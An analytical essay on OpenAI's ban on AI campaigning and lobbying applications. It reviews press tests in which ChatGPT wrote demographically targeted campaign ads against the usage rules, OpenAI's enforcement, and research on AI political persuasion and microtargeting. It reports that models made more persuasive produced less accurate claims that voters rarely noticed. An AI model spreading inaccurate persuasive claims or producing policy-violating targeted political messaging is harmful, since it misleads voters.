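The Washington Post published the first such test in August 2023. One prompt was "Write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump", and another asked for a case to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. Engadget reported that ChatGPT answered both immediately. The first reply promised economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family, and the second listed Biden policies that benefited young urban voters.

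This is strong evidence that ChatGPT allowed what OpenAI's rules prohibited. The March 2023 rules applied to people using ChatGPT and prohibited aiming campaign material at specific demographics, which both prompts asked it to do.

Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the Post that the company did not want its safeguards to accidentally block harmless material, such as disease prevention campaigns or marketing for small businesses. The worry is legitimate, since a crude filter against messages aimed at women in their 40s could block a reminder about cancer screening. But both of the Post's prompts named a presidential candidate and asked for votes, so OpenAI could have refused them with little risk to health campaigns.

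On 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its election post, Jesse McCrosky ran a similar test for the Mozilla Foundation (2024). Using an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription, he generated personalized campaign ads for several imagined voters in about five minutes, without any tricks to get around refusals. He concluded that OpenAI did not appear to be enforcing its policy.

McCrosky's test showed that ChatGPT did not refuse his requests, but he may not have broken a rule. If the January 2024 clause applied only to builders, an ordinary subscriber was free to request such advertisements, and OpenAI had no campaigning rule to enforce against him. The test also could not detect later checks. McCrosky acknowledged that OpenAI might send suspicious conversations to human reviewers, though he had heard nothing from the company when he wrote.

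His finding still matters for builders because, if the model readily writes targeted advertisements in ChatGPT, it probably won't reliably refuse the same request inside a GPT. OpenAI would then have to find the offending application instead.

### OpenAI's account of its enforcement

OpenAI has described its enforcement mainly as monitoring. In 2023 it told Semafor about a classifier meant to detect large volumes of political text. Such a tool might catch a firm that produced thousands of emails but miss a reporter who typed two prompts, so the Post's August 2023 test does not show that the classifier failed. Semafor noted that OpenAI did not yet publish regular reports on how often it caught violators.

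In slides from May 2024, OpenAI claimed that its policy "actively prevents" people from building campaigning and lobbying applications. People had built Dean.Bot and the GPTs in the Store, which contradicts this claim. OpenAI also described its monitoring as proactive in the slides. It may well have removed other applications that nobody reported on, but a news outlet noticed the problem first with both Dean.Bot and "Fraud Kejri".

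After the US election, OpenAI released its counts of refused image requests and referrals to CanIVote.org. It said that around 2 million ChatGPT responses on election day and the day after had directed people to news sources for results. It also said it had seen no evidence that covert influence operations using its models had gone viral or built lasting audiences in connection with the US election.

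None of these figures measures enforcement of the campaigning ban. OpenAI refused the requests for pictures of five politicians under a rule about images of real people, and many of the requests may have been jokes. The referrals show that ChatGPT gave voters a useful link. The finding on influence operations concerns people who hide their identity, while a campaign that sends AI-written fundraising emails normally signs them. To judge enforcement, outsiders would need to know how many applications and accounts OpenAI investigated under the ban, how many it shut down, and how it found them.

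In May 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) that candidates, especially Republicans, were using AI in their campaigns. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for that year's midterms. A week before the vote, it opened an election "war room" to watch for violations of its terms and rogue behavior by models, according to Parks's *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (2026).

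## Has the reason OpenAI gave for the ban held up?

In January 2024 OpenAI argued that its tools might be good at personalized persuasion but that it did not yet know how good, so people should not build campaigning or lobbying applications until it did. Large experiments since then have found that AI changes people's political opinions, at least for a while. In most of the experiments, though, giving the AI personal data about its audience made it little more persuasive.

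OpenAI never said what finding would lead it to lift the ban, so no experiment could have ended the ban by itself. The company could keep the ban as a protection if AI proved highly persuasive, and its post did not commit it to changing the rule if AI proved only weakly persuasive.

### Does AI persuade people?

In most of the experiments, some participants read an AI-written message or chat with an AI that argues for one side of a political issue, while a control group gets no such persuasion. Researchers then compare how strongly the groups agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

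*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which even short AI-written messages shifted attitudes on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied AI persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

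In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI model changed people's candidate preferences. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

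By 2026 AI could beat expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved participants 4.6 points further. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity.

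AI seems to beat human debaters mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results don't measure how many votes a campaign could win. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were paid volunteers, whereas a voter can ignore an unexpected text. The participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). People may also resist a chatbot they think is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in conversations about economic misconceptions, and a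 chatbot that openly works for a candidate would probably meet similar resistance.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This eases concern about long-term changes in opinion more than concern about elections, since a campaign can have AI talk to voters in the last weeks before the vote.

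Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that work, note that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. A ten-point shift in support for a policy therefore doesn't imply a similar shift in turnout or votes.

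### Does personalization add much?

OpenAI's stated concern was personalized persuasion, so the experiments that compare tailored and generic messages bear on it most directly.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Some participants read a message tailored to up to nine of their own traits, such as age or party. Others read a generic message or one tailored to the wrong traits. The generic messages moved opinions by an average of 6.20 points and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more traits did not reliably make its messages more persuasive.

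The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes. That would be a weakness of one model and one method, so better tailoring might still work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that the result did not rule this out.

Other experiments on written messages have had conflicting results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), published two weeks after OpenAI's post, found that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

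*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence that personalization can make AI more persuasive. The study assigned 900 people to short online debates against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human when it lacked the information, and human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had it.

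The 81.2% figure refers to odds, not to the share of people who changed their minds, and the plausible range runs from 26% to 161%. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Personalized GPT-4's advantage over GPT-4 without personal data was only narrowly statistically significant. Participants also defended sides that the researchers had assigned at random, which is an unusual way to discuss politics.

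The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller benefit from personalization. They tried three ways of personalizing conversations, including training models on data about participants' attitudes and demographics. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

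This is the best estimate so far of how much personal data usually adds to persuasion, because the sample was large. Salvi and colleagues may have found a bigger benefit because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It could not present its opponent with a large number of facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalization help, and by how much, than whether personalization works, because a system with personal data can do everything that a system without it can. That is right in principle, but GPT-4 sometimes used the data badly, and its tailored messages then did worse than generic ones.

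### What does a small effect mean for the ban?

If personalization adds little, OpenAI's reason for the ban looks weaker, but the ban itself may still be justified. A generic message that moves opinions by six points is a bigger concern than tailoring that adds less than half a point. OpenAI would have had a better argument for banning all campaigning applications if it had left out the word "personalized".

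The small effect is a bigger problem for the January 2024 clause's example, campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts tested almost exactly this kind of tailoring and found no advantage. Campaigns may still want to tailor messages, since a language model can produce another version at almost no cost and even a tiny gain could be worth having.

"Personalized persuasion" can also have a broader meaning that includes adapting to what a person says during a conversation, even if the AI knows nothing about them beforehand. In the 2025 experiments, a model without personal data still read and responded to each participant's replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of giving the model personal data, not the effect of responding to what the participant says.

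Sam Altman seems to have been thinking of persuasion through conversation. At a May 2024 event, published by Brookings as *Shifting geopolitics in the age of AI* (2024), he said that the predicted flood of misinformation had not appeared and that he was more worried about "1 to 1 persuasion that you just couldn't do before". If so, the later experiments support OpenAI's concern, and a rule would best target campaign chatbots, which pose a greater risk than mailing lists sorted by age.

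### Lobbying

The experiments with voters provide little evidence about lobbying, where the audience is a small number of officials with staff and advisers. The most relevant evidence was available before OpenAI's post. In May 2023, Semafor described a Cornell University experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on subjects such as gun control and reproductive rights. People wrote some of the emails and AI wrote the others. Legislators were "only slightly less likely" to answer the AI-written ones.

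The experiment measured whether legislators replied to the letters, not whether any of them changed position. It suggests that AI can write letters that pass for ordinary mail from constituents. A lobbying group could use such letters to make a few supporters look like thousands, and legislators would then misjudge what their voters want. OpenAI did not give this kind of deception about numbers as its reason for the ban.

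Semafor also cites the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argue that generative AI will probably make influential lobbyists more influential. That is a plausible reason to restrict professional lobbying tools, but not to stop a residents' group from using AI to write to its council. It could even be a reason to let such groups use AI, because they cannot afford lobbyists.

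### How OpenAI's reasoning changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from those tests, leaving OpenAI to manage the risk through monitoring and its usage rules.

This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning OpenAI gave in January 2024. The ban was supposed to last until OpenAI knew more about persuasion, but the company was now using the ban in place of one of its ways of learning more. OpenAI may have continued to study persuasion elsewhere, and academics and the UK AI Security Institute were running large experiments on its models. Still, developers waiting for OpenAI to finish its research had less reason to expect that it would.

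In 2026 OpenAI gave a different reason. Its help page on campaigning restrictions says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its 2026 election post adds that the ban continues while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies develop norms for AI in politics.

The new reason fits the rule better because it applies to identical messages as well as tailored ones and doesn't depend on OpenAI being ignorant about its own products. Evidence that AI persuades well now supports the ban, whereas under the old reasoning it would at least have ended the uncertainty that justified the ban.

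Some evidence also suggests that people are uncomfortable with these uses. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a human campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them. It reports that people penalise campaigns both for trying to persuade them and for using AI.

But OpenAI has again given no test for when the ban should end. It would be hard to tell when society had adapted, and OpenAI has not said who would decide. The company could use this reasoning to justify keeping the ban for decades or dropping it next year.

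Another problem with the total ban is that it gives voters no experience with campaign chatbots built on OpenAI's models. At the Brookings event, Altman defended releasing technology in stages so that OpenAI could see how people used it and society could gradually get used to it. A limited trial, with labelled chatbots and published results, would fit that approach better. OpenAI could reply that an election is a bad place for a trial because the people affected include voters who never agreed to take part.

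### The case for the ban

AI removes a limit on how many people a campaign can talk to. The median canvasser in the 2026 experiments had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the AI agents some campaigns use to text voters can hold thousands of conversations in a day. At that rate, one system could match a canvasser's career total within days. Even if each conversation had a small effect, the total effect could be large.

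In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, participants mostly failed to notice false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread inaccuracies even when the models are told to be truthful.

OpenAI could have chosen a narrower rule that prohibited only deceptive campaigning. An honest campaign could follow that rule and still send thousands of voters false claims that nobody had checked. Voters may also be misled about whom they are talking to. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes bots that campaigns have taught to sound like their candidate.

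Finally, waiting was a sensible choice for 2024, because OpenAI can lift a ban at any time but a country cannot easily rerun an election. When the company published its post, dozens of countries were due to vote within the year, and most of the important experiments had not yet been done. The ban is harder to defend as a permanent policy, because it burdens campaigns for as long as it lasts.

The ban also burdens small campaigns. CBS News interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, whose team used AI to text voters although he said he was "personally pretty against AI". His campaign wanted more voters to feel that it was listening to them. A well-funded opponent could hire people to do the same work.

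### Objections and replies

One objection is that campaigns will use other models. Delphi tried to do this with Dean.Bot in 2024, and by 2026 AI texting was spreading among American campaigns. The experiments strengthen this objection. In the 2025 study, xAI's Grok-3 was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed best. A campaign could therefore find a persuasive model elsewhere if the supplier allowed political use.

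OpenAI can answer that it is responsible for its own products, whatever other companies do, and that even an imperfect ban makes misuse less convenient. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's conduct but a weaker one of the 2026 reasoning, because the public gains little time to adapt if campaigns can get the same service elsewhere. Campaigns that obey the rules may also be at a disadvantage to those that do not.

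Another objection is that the line between allowed and prohibited uses is arbitrary. Under the 2026 rules, a campaign can use ChatGPT to analyse data for a housing policy and draft a speech about it, but not to mass-produce social media posts promoting it. The speech would contain the same argument as the posts and might reach more people.

OpenAI would answer that a person has to deliver the speech, which limits how many speeches a campaign can give and leaves someone accountable for the words. Any rule about scale will also produce odd results in borderline cases. But the evidence gives good grounds for treating chatbots differently from speeches, since conversations persuade more than written messages and AI can hold so many at once. The grounds for banning a message to one segment of voters are much weaker when a human has reviewed every word.

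The last objection is that voters did not choose OpenAI, a private company, to decide which political speech its tools may assist. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper that companies that supply persuasive AI could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will generate arguments for.

A ban that applies to every party is less open to this abuse than a service OpenAI offers to only some campaigns. Allowing everything would also be a political choice, because the campaigns best able to pay for and deploy AI would benefit most. But the ban doesn't affect all campaigns equally, since a campaign with few volunteers gives up more than one with many.

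Legislators could settle the matter with a law that applied to every AI company. OpenAI supports two US bills on AI and elections. As the company describes them, one would prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would require voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither would cover an honest campaign that used AI to text a million voters, so for now each AI company decides whether to allow that use.
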